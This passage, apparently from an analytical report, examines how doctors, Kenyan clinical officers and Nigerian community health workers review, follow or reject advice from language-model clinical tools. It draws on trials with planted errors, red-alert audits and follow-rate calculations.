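Rosbach and colleagues tried to separate experience from confidence among the 28 pathology experts. Participants with more professional experience tended to rely less on the AI, as did those with more confidence in their own first estimates. Those who were more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more, possibly because agreement with it makes people feel sure of themselves. If so, a worker's certainty about the app's advice should not reassure her supervisor. Participants also relied more on the AI under time pressure, so a senior clinician in a crowded clinic may check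 less carefully than one in an experiment.

### From doctors to community health workers

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. If a first-year radiology resident follows more wrong advice than a fifth-year, a CHW with four weeks of training might follow more still, but the evidence for such a trend is thin. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, mentions only three studies that suggest vulnerability differs by role and experience.

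The results also show no consistent effect of seniority that could be extrapolated to CHWs. Seniority made wrong estimates almost harmless in one experiment, roughly doubled accuracy under wrong suggestions in another, and barely changed the fall in accuracy in the third. Everyone in the three experiments had far more training than a CHW. Even the least experienced radiologists were doctors, and the Swedish students were near the end of medical school and had completed an ear, nose and throat course.

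The size of the fall in accuracy can be misleading when a CHW's accuracy without advice is already low. Suppose a CHW with no advice would correctly refer 20% of women with early signs of pre-eclampsia. False reassurance can lower that figure by at most 20 percentage points. A doctor who would refer 90% could fall by 40 points, which looks like much worse automation bias, but would still refer half of the women. The share of women referred after the reviewer reads the advice is what matters for patients, so an experiment with CHWs should report that figure as well as the fall.

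The task also differs. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again. A CHW who reads that a pregnant woman should rest has one advantage, because she can ask the woman more questions and perhaps take her blood pressure, but she has to know which questions to ask. Written advice may also come with reasons and citations, and even experienced dermatologists seldom resisted a wrong answer when its sources seemed to support it.

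But CHWs do have experience with some tasks. If the breast rotation protected the advanced residents, narrow training may matter more than general medical education. A worker who has practised the rule that convulsions in a young child mean referral might notice a missing referral as reliably as a junior doctor, yet miss a wrong dose of a drug she has never handled. Years of service may help her less than they help a radiologist, because long work as an ASHA builds confidence and local knowledge but does not necessarily teach pharmacology. Knowing about AI does not replace this clinical knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that in a trial in Pakistan, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians with AI training.

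A common proposal is for clinicians to write down their own decision before they see the AI's. This might protect the habit of thinking first, and it would show a supervisor how often workers change their decisions after seeing the app's. But a CHW who consults the app because she has no answer may have nothing to write down. The practice doesn't fully protect doctors either. The dermatologists all recorded an answer before they saw the tool's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted.

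## Fully qualified doctors given wrong advice by ChatGPT

The dermatologists who abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers were choosing from printed options. A doctor in a clinic has to come up with the diagnosis herself, and she may well have ChatGPT open as she does. American and European rules rely on her to notice when its advice is wrong. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, cautions that people do not always review AI output as effectively and consistently as such arrangements assume. To measure how wrong advice affects qualified doctors, researchers have to plant errors in the advice that some doctors receive but not others, as a team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) did in 2025.

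### The trial in Pakistan

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had a medical degree and had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically. Physicians with only provisional registration with the national medical council could take part, so some may have graduated only recently.

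Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, and use conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see only unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and states that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

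Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan the team registered beforehand, describes the scoring. For each case, the doctor lists three possible diagnoses and earns a point for each plausible one. The doctor also names the findings that support and oppose each diagnosis, gives a leading diagnosis and proposes up to three next steps. For these parts, a partly correct answer earns one point and a fully correct answer earns two. The final score is the total expressed as a percentage.

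A doctor who adopts the wrong diagnosis will probably also list the wrong evidence and order the wrong test, so one piece of bad advice can make the doctor lose points in several places. The team also scored the leading diagnosis separately.

| Outcome | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
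| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

The statistical adjustment makes both differences somewhat larger than the simple gaps between the averages, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, and the second group received sound advice on three of them. If those doctors did as well as the comparison group on those three, they must have averaged about 62% on the other three, on both measures. Wrong advice would then have lowered the score for the leading diagnosis by about 29 points. This rough estimate is closer to the effect of a single bad recommendation than the overall averages are. It also suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the advice, since a group that copied every planted error would probably have scored much lower.

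The doctors could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's advice. NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group did. The planted errors could not have misled the rest, so the effect on doctors who read them was probably larger than the averages suggest. The similar rates also suggest that seeing a few errors did not stop many doctors from consulting ChatGPT.

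Some conditions favoured the doctors. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which is probably more than a crowded clinic allows, and errors in half the recommendations gave them more reason for suspicion than a mostly reliable tool would. But they could not examine patients or ask further questions. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here than in most studies because the researchers supplied the errors. A newer model would give doctors fewer errors to catch, but how well they caught the remaining ones may depend on how convincing those errors were.

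The trial shows that doctors can finish a 20-hour course on AI and still lose a good deal of accuracy to errors they should be able to recognise, which ought to worry any hospital that treats such a course as its safeguard. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a newsletter article by a physician, reads the trial as finding that AI training made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show that, because every participant had the training, and untrained doctors might have done twice as badly.

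The trial's two outcomes are scores, so they don't directly measure overreliance or show how many errors the doctors noticed. In a September 2026 study that Ashoo cites, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in information from GPT-4o.

Wrong advice from other kinds of AI has had similar effects. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, although in some of the studies participants agreed with it less often than with correct advice.

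### Wrong information or automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that inaccurate information of any kind harms diagnostic reasoning, so the fall in scores need not show automation bias. The two groups in Pakistan received advice that differed in accuracy, but both knew it came from ChatGPT, so comparing them doesn't show whether the source mattered. The doctors might have done just as badly if a senior colleague had written the same flawed notes.

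To settle this, a trial would need two groups of doctors who believe a colleague wrote the advice, one reading the same flawed text and the other the sound text. If the flawed advice lowered scores by 12 points when attributed to ChatGPT and by 9 when attributed to a colleague, then 9 points would be the ordinary effect of being misinformed, and only the remaining 3 could count as extra deference to a machine. It would also help to record what the doctors looked up before they answered, since a doctor can check carefully and still be wrong.

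Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made this comparison with chest X-rays, before chatbots were in common use. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight cases each, with a suggested diagnosis that was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

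Wrong advice considerably reduced accuracy in both specialties, and its supposed source made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed it came from an AI, but it misled them just as much. So a low opinion of AI, which training might encourage, did not protect them.

Individual doctors varied widely. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and 17% rejected the wrong advice both times. For radiologists, both figures were 28%. None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled. Two cases per doctor are too few to identify a reliable reviewer confidently, but the lack of predictors suggests that a clinic would struggle to choose one from CVs.

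If LLMs have the same effect as those labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that "automation bias" is the wrong name for much of the problem. But regulators would still have a problem, because a doctor who is misled by ChatGPT lets its error reach the patient, even if a colleague could have misled the doctor just as easily.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to machines in particular, teaching them how LLMs fail should help. If any wrong suggestion sways them, whether it comes from a machine or a person, they need a separate source of information or a chance to work further through the case before they see the suggestion. Gaube and colleagues proposed showing AI advice only on request. In the Pakistan trial, doctors saw the advice only if they asked for it, and scores still fell. The trial had no group that saw the advice automatically, so it is unclear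 whether showing it only on request made the fall smaller.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. Some indirect evidence comes from the same team's previous trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. From December 2024 to May 2025, 58 physicians with similar training diagnosed up to six cases each. Those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%, and those who could also use GPT-4o scored 71.4%.

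Doctors in the later trial scored 73.3% when half of the recommendations they received contained planted errors, far above the unaided doctors in the earlier trial. This doesn't establish that advice with planted errors is better than no advice, because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too. The later test may also have been easier, since its comparison group scored 13.5 points more than the GPT-4o users in the earlier trial. A flawed recommendation can also contain plenty of sound material. Still, the gain from access to GPT-4o in the earlier trial was about twice the loss from planted errors in the later one, and real advice from a good model is wrong much less than half the time.

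GPT-4o alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so their review lowered the average quality of the result. But the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A reviewer of a village chatbot would have to catch missed danger signs very similar to these red flags, but the reviewers in this study had medical degrees.

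### Learning from patients' outcomes

A doctor who follows bad advice may see how the patient fares and learn to distrust the tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and a simulated AI that was not a language model. In their first experiment, each of 105 physicians saw 60 patients one at a time. The AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

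The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it in both categories. Yet the physicians gave it to 89% of the patients in the "high" category and only 56% of those in the "low" one. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both categories. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" category and 51 for the "low" one.

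The results could make the label look correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low" patients, because fewer "low" patients got the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each category, or treat more of the patients the AI had marked as poor candidates.

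In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too. Vinas and colleagues gave the physicians instant and complete feedback, which few clinics can match. If a health worker tells a pregnant woman to rest at home and the woman then goes to a hospital in another district, the worker may never hear that the advice was wrong. So using a chatbot for a long time is unlikely, by itself, to teach a reviewer where the chatbot fails.

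### A warning next to the advice

Doctors who follow wrong advice sometimes have doubts about it. In the X-ray experiment, they felt less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong. A timely warning might prompt doctors who have doubts to check the advice again, and the team at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) designed another trial to test such a warning. The registry record, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes a plan for 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training in using LLMs to diagnose six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. Three of the recommendations contain planted errors.

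This time both groups get the same flawed advice, but only one also gets the "nudge", a change in presentation that leaves the doctor free to choose. Any difference between the groups must come from the nudge, so the objection about inaccurate information doesn't apply.

The nudge has two parts. At the top of the panel, doctors see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation they see a colour that represents confidence in that particular answer. To choose the colour, the researchers ask three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, to rate their confidence in the recommendation. They then compare the average with ChatGPT's baseline accuracy:

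| Colour | Average confidence of the three models | Example, if the baseline is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below the baseline | Ratings of 95, 90 and 70 (average 85) |
| Orange | Above the baseline but below 100% | Ratings of 100, 95 and 90 (average 95) |
| Green | 100% | All three models give 100 |

Using models from three companies gives some protection against one overconfident model, but much less against mistakes that all three would make. The models learned from overlapping material, and one of them checks advice from a product built on that same model. If all three have the same knowledge gap, they can all be confidently wrong, and the doctor sees orange or even green.

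The planted errors may hide this weakness. When a researcher inserts a flaw into a recommendation, a model that would have handled the case correctly has a good chance of spotting it. But when ChatGPT makes an error unprompted, whatever led it to the wrong answer may also lead similar models to accept it. So a signal could work well in this trial and fail on the errors that reach real patients. A better test would be to collect cases that the model got wrong on its own and count how many the signal marks red.

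Red signals would also be more reliable in the trial than in a clinic where errors are rarer. Suppose the signal turns red for 75% of wrong recommendations and 20% of sound ones. With equal numbers of each, as in the trial, about four out of five red signals would point to a real error. In the hypothetical clinic with 80 harmful and 920 sound recommendations, the signal would turn red for 60 harmful ones and 184 sound ones, so three out of four warnings would be false. Doctors might reasonably start to ignore them. The other 20 harmful recommendations would appear in orange or green, and could look safer than they would with no signal, as unflagged prescriptions did to the Australian students.

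Even a correct red warning only alerts the reviewer that the answer may be wrong. A physician can then reconsider the diagnosis or look something up, but a CHW is no closer to the right answer unless she has someone to ask.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers also try to make advice easier to check by showing its sources. In an August 2026 dermatology study of Llama-4 Scout, a 2025 model, Chanda and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept both good and bad advice when the citations seemed to support it.

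| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the tool's correct answer after a wrong first answer | Abandoned a correct first answer when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The difference was larger in the harmful column. Still, it was reasonable for the physicians to use apparent support as a guide. On questions that three physicians rated, the tool was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Apparent support is useful on average, but dangerous in the minority of cases where the answer is wrong and a reviewer needs to catch the error.

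Doubting the tool also led to mistakes. When no citation seemed supportive, the physicians kept 23 correct answers that the tool contradicted, but they rejected its correct answer 33 times. A rule such as "ignore any answer without a convincing source" would therefore have prevented some errors but blocked a larger number of corrections.

The researchers had hidden the titles of the textbooks and guidelines and highlighted the relevant sentences, so the physicians were probably not swayed by a source's reputation or missing the key passage in a long document. Chanda and colleagues think the problem was passages that covered the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer was correct.

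No group saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show that citations made the physicians worse reviewers. The researchers propose an experiment that would present correct and incorrect answers in four ways: with passages that support the answer, with passages that only match its topic, with passages that contradict it, and with no passages.

Ashoo divides the checking of a sourced answer into three steps: confirming that the cited information is in the source, then that it has been interpreted properly, and finally that the conclusion suits the patient. Only the first step is straightforward. For the child who weighs 10 kg, a chatbot could cite a real passage stating that adults may take 500 mg of paracetamol four times a day. A CHW who looked for the number would find it there, so the wrong dose would appear to be supported.

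## How clinical officers in Kenya handled harmful advice and sound alerts

Two studies from the Nairobi area examined the same tool, AI Consult, at the 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private company. They come closer to ordinary care than most of the experiments on doctors, which used planted errors and cases on paper or on a screen. In the Penda studies, the errors were the model's own, the patients were real, and clinical officers with a three-year diploma checked the advice. The officers let more than half of the harmful advice through, at least in part, and also passed over a lot of advice that could have helped.

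AI Consult reads what the officer types into the patient's electronic record and comments on it. In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, the officer had to click a button to get advice. The second version, from January 2025, starts automatically when she finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. It shows one of three coloured signals, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). A green tick means the tool has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she may open or leave. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues, but she can keep her plan unchanged. Both versions ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

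Kenya's medical device regulator decided that it did not have authority over the second version, so the clinical officer's judgement was the main check. The American exemption from FDA review relies on the same kind of check.

### Harmful advice in the 2024 records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined the first version. They recruited Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which an officer had asked for advice. For each one, the doctors compared the officer's first notes, the advice and the final record.

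The doctors found invented or inaccurate content in 50 answers (3.4%). Some of it was easy to spot, such as when the model expanded FGC, short for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". In other answers, the model flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level and readings there tend to be lower. A Nairobi officer may be better able to catch that mistake than a specialist abroad.

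Harmful recommendations were more common, appearing in 115 consultations (7.8%). The doctors rated 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most frequent problems were unsuitable drugs (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (37), while only six involved a wrong dose. In one case, an officer followed the model's advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. In another, the officer overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the right diagnosis and referred the patient.

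The doctors also criticised the diagnostic reasoning in some answers. One answer left out a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, which can be a sign of a pregnancy outside the womb and potentially fatal bleeding. Another was falsely reassuring about a raised white blood cell count.

The final record reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 consultations, or 58%. The officer appeared to adopt it fully in 25 of these and partly in 42. The officer did not act on it in the other 48.

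Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on the model's harmful advice than on its helpful advice. In 547 consultations, the officers' first notes already contained a safety concern. After the advice, they removed the risk fully in 67 of these and partly in 51, a total of 118, or 22%. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as full corrections, but its results give this breakdown.) In 362 consultations, the model gave helpful guidance but the officer still went ahead with a potentially harmful plan.

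### Did the model cause the errors?

Comparing 58% with 22% probably makes the officers look worse than they were, because harmful advice can reach the final record without any action from the officer, while following helpful advice usually requires her to change her plan. Suppose an officer writes down an antibiotic for a child with a cold, the model marks it as correct, and she leaves her notes alone. The harmful advice is now in the final record, although she would have prescribed the antibiotic anyway. If the model had marked it as wrong, she would have had to delete it to count as following good advice.

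This seems to have happened often. The researchers audited the major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the officer's notes. Many were also judgement calls, and one reviewer had raised 10 of the 37. The paper doesn't report a similar audit of the minor concerns, or how many of the 67 harmful items in the final records were there before the officer asked for advice. So the study can't show how often the model's advice caused an error the officer would otherwise have avoided.

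The 58% is still a fair measure of how often the reviewer failed to catch harmful advice. The child with a cold gets the antibiotic either way, and the tool has made the officer more confident in prescribing it when it could have prevented the prescription.

An officer may also have decided what to do before she clicked the button but not yet typed it. In Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by having health workers draft a care plan before they saw the model's feedback.

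The Kenyan sample was also unusual because it included only consultations in which the officer chose the longest form of advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers used this form alone in 9% to 13% of visits with AI Consult in those months. Most preferred a one-paragraph summary, and one clinician said the long form was better for learning and complex cases. Harmful advice may be more or less common in the summaries that officers usually read.

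Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the consultations with potentially harmful advice and found no patient harmed by it.

### A thousand red alerts

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested the second version from April to July 2025. This version ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Of 103 clinical officers, 52 had the tool and 51 used the same record system without it. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Treatment counted as failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed referral.

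The two groups of officers saw patients in different mixes of clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. After this adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial began four days after an earlier rollout of the tool ended in almost the same clinics. Some officers in the comparison group may have learned from the tool only weeks before, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

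A side analysis says more about how well officers check advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts, which appear when the tool judges the officer's notes to be wrong or harmful. The panel rated 918 of the alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A flow diagram in Agweyu and colleagues' trial report traces what the officers did with each group:

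| Panel's rating of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Officers followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts at least partly (60%) and 9 fully (21%). They followed 712 of the 918 sound alerts at least partly (78%) and 180 fully (20%). If partial following counts, their calibrated trust was 0.18, about half that of the trusting reviewer in the hypothetical clinic with 1,000 consultations. If only full following counts, it was roughly zero. They rejected 40% of unsafe alerts outright, compared with 22% of sound ones, so they had some sense of which alerts were wrong.

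The sample of 42 unsafe alerts is small, so the true share that officers follow could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 73%. Cases where officers partly followed an alert are also hard to interpret, because an officer who takes only the harmless part of an unsafe alert has arguably reviewed it well.

The 60% is close to the 58% from 2024, but it is better evidence that the model influenced the officers. A red alert signals a possible problem with an officer's notes, so the officer normally has to change them to follow it.

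The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Officers had followed the alert partly in 487 of these cases, not at all in 214, and fully in 15. Officers also fully followed 15 neutral and unsafe alerts in total, which suggests that the panel judged decisions largely by the quality of the advice. An officer may have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as the drug being out of stock or the patient being unable to pay for the test.

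Even so, the officers clearly neglected some sound advice. The panel accepted only 18 of their 232 outright refusals as justified. Of those 232 refusals, 206 were of sound alerts, so the panel must have considered at least 188 of these unjustified.

### How the same officers could make both mistakes

If officers accept or reject a model's advice for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right, the same group is likely to trust the model too much in some cases and too little in others.

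One such reason is reluctance to change a plan. An officer who reads all the advice but never changes anything will leave harmful advice in the record when it supports one of her mistakes, and ignore sound advice when it would correct one. She does badly on both counts without deferring to the model. In the 2024 review, officers made no changes in response to the model in 917 consultations (62%). Some staff interviewed by Obong'o and colleagues said they used the tool to confirm their decisions, and someone who wants confirmation will probably welcome advice that matches her decision even when both are wrong.

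Convenience may partly explain why officers followed unsafe red alerts. Reluctance to change their plans can't, since those alerts called for a change. Korom and colleagues found that some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines, and that officers found it uncomfortable to change a plan they had already explained. An early alert that suggests a common drug is therefore easier to follow than a late one that suggests a referral, even when the referral is the sound advice.

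The model's more obvious mistakes may also have made staff trust it less. Staff told Obong'o and colleagues that the first version sometimes recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or tests that their clinics rarely did, and that it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. An officer notices these harmless errors because she knows her own pharmacy. They can lower her confidence in the tool, but she may still not notice when it leaves out a serious diagnosis.

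More training would not necessarily make people use sound advice. In discussing the 2024 records, Agweyu and colleagues cite a Google experiment with simulated patients and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model. Nurse practitioners and physician associates who had the system appeared to do better than primary care doctors, although the doctors were more confident.

Penda did get officers to respond to more alerts. Before the trial, it compared officers who used the second version of the tool with colleagues whose alerts were hidden. At first, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

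However, an officer who rightly overrides an unsafe alert leaves it unresolved, which worsens her score on this measure. In that period, following the tool seems to have helped on balance, since independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. (OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to write it.) But a lower rate of unresolved alerts doesn't show that officers got better at telling sound alerts from unsafe ones. The later trial added no incentives for following the tool.

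### What binding alerts would change

A clinic could make red alerts binding, so that the officer can't continue until she has done what the tool recommends. Among the 1,000 alerts in the trial, this would have raised the number of sound alerts that officers followed in full from 180 to 918, and the number of unsafe ones from 9 to 42. Patients would lose whatever protection the officers gave them against bad advice. In the trial, officers refused outright 6 of the 11 alerts that the panel rated worst.

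If alerts were binding, 738 more sound alerts would be followed in full, along with 33 more unsafe ones, a ratio of about 22 to 1. The two kinds may not matter equally, however. Penda set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs such as temperature were missing, and following such an alert will often make no difference to the patient, while an unsafe alert might lead to a drug that the patient should not have. Binding alerts would hurt patients overall if following an unsafe alert does, on average, more than 22 times as much harm as following a sound one does good. Nobody has measured that harm or benefit, and the trial's main result gives no firm evidence that patients gained from the sound alerts.

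A newer model would probably produce fewer unsafe alerts than GPT-4o, which would strengthen the case for making alerts binding. But binding alerts would still prevent officers from acting on information that nobody had typed in. In the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and Korom and colleagues took this as a sign that the officers were learning to avoid mistakes. If alerts were binding, a similar fall could mean that officers had learned to write notes that avoid triggering alerts. The case for making alerts binding is stronger for a few fixed rules, such as referral after convulsions, than for anything the model flags.

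Making alerts binding would also not prevent errors the tool misses. Independent doctors in the earlier study found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. These figures are rough because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Still, a green signal on a faulty plan is false reassurance.

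### How safe the trial shows the tool to be

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the model's assistance was safe. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths during the trial to the tool. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, senior author Bilal Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" because officers with the tool made better decisions but their patients did not measurably benefit.

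The conclusion is reasonable for common harms but much weaker for rare ones. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events, and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. In the main comparison, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, as did 17 in the other group. The confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds with the tool to 94% higher odds. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

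The trial could have missed rare but serious harm. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 1,600, about three such cases would be expected among the 4,693 patients whose officers had it, but there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate the tool would seriously harm 250 patients annually. The trial makes a higher rate unlikely, provided that the reviewers would have recognised every case the tool caused, which is difficult when the harm comes from something the tool left out.

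The trial also excluded routine antenatal visits and patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral when they arrived. It therefore left out many patients with obvious danger signs and many pregnant women whose early symptoms an officer might overlook. The patients it included attended urban clinics with laboratories, regular audits and peer review, which may have caught some mistakes that would go unnoticed in a rural public clinic.

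## How community health extension workers in Nigeria sorted good recommendations from bad

In Abaluck and colleagues' trial in Kano, northern Nigeria, community health extension workers (CHEWs) drafted plans before seeing the model's feedback. These drafts let the researchers separate the model's influence from the workers' own ideas more clearly than the Kenyan records allowed. A physician also examined each patient. The workers followed recommendations that agreed with the physician's plan only slightly more often than those that disagreed with it.

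### Two plans and a physician for every patient

The trial ran from January to May 2025 in two private clinics and covered 660 visits handled by 21 community health extension workers (CHEWs). The CHEW questioned and examined the patient, then wrote a note with her findings, a diagnosis and a plan for tests, drugs and advice. The record system sent this note to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024. The trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), specifies the exact version. The prompt instructed the model to respond as a senior physician, ideally starting with two or three short, practical sentences.

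The CHEW read the feedback and could then revise her plan. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and adopt only advice they agreed with. For ethical reasons, neither version of the plan affected the patient's care. A physician then saw the patient, starting from the beginning, and provided the treatment. The physician later rated both plans without being told which was which.

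The blinding was imperfect. Until late February, a software error always showed physicians the initial plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings from the last 491 visits. Physicians who guessed which plan was revised were right 58% of the time, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

After receiving the feedback, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a drug the patient needed fell by only 2.5 points, from 38%. Tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

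### Deriving the follow-rates

To find out why so many changes achieved so little, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5, a 2025 model, to sort the recommendations by whether they would move the CHEW's first plan towards the physician's or away from it. For example, dropping an antibiotic that the physician had not prescribed would move the plan closer, while adding a test that the physician had not ordered would move it further away. GPT-5 then compared the CHEW's two plans to determine whether she had followed each recommendation.

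The model recommended an average of 3.757 changes per patient. Of these, 1.980 would have moved the plan towards the physician's and 1.324 would have moved it away, while the direction of the rest was unclear. The workers followed 0.739 of the first kind and 0.444 of the second:

Follow-rate, towards the physician's plan = 0.739 ÷ 1.980 = 37%

Follow-rate, away from the physician's plan = 0.444 ÷ 1.324 = 34%

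The paper presents the result differently, reporting that 58% of the recommended changes that workers followed moved the plan towards the physician's. That is only five percentage points better than choosing at random, since 53% of all the recommendations moved it in that direction.

The same division is possible for each kind of recommendation:

| Kind of recommendation | Followed, towards the physician's plan | Followed, away from it | Gap, in points |
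|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.739 of 1.980 (37%) | 0.444 of 1.324 (34%) | 4 |
| Prescriptions | 0.252 of 0.488 (52%) | 0.150 of 0.429 (35%) | 17 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.178 of 0.369 (48%) | 0.219 of 0.486 (45%) | 3 |
| Advice to the patient | 0.122 of 0.362 (34%) | 0.018 of 0.157 (11%) | 22 |
| History and examination | 0.178 of 0.733 (24%) | 0.050 of 0.219 (23%) | 1 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates.)

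If the physician's plan is the standard, the workers' calibrated trust is the overall gap, which is only 0.04. The Kenyan officers scored 0.18 when partial following counted, but the two scores use different standards because a panel judged the safety of the Kenyan alerts. Across the 658 patients in this analysis, the model made about 1,300 recommendations of the first kind and 870 of the second, so the true gap could be roughly anywhere from zero to 0.08.

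The overall figure understates how well workers told good recommendations from bad within some categories. Recommendations about history and examination, such as measuring the blood pressure again, mostly pointed towards the physician's plan, but workers seldom followed them. Recommendations about tests more often pointed away from it, and workers followed nearly half. If each category had contained the same mix of good and bad recommendations, the overall gap would have been nine or ten points. Workers may also have followed more of the history and examination recommendations than the records show, because a CHEW who asked the suggested question, heard "no" and wrote nothing down would appear to have ignored it.

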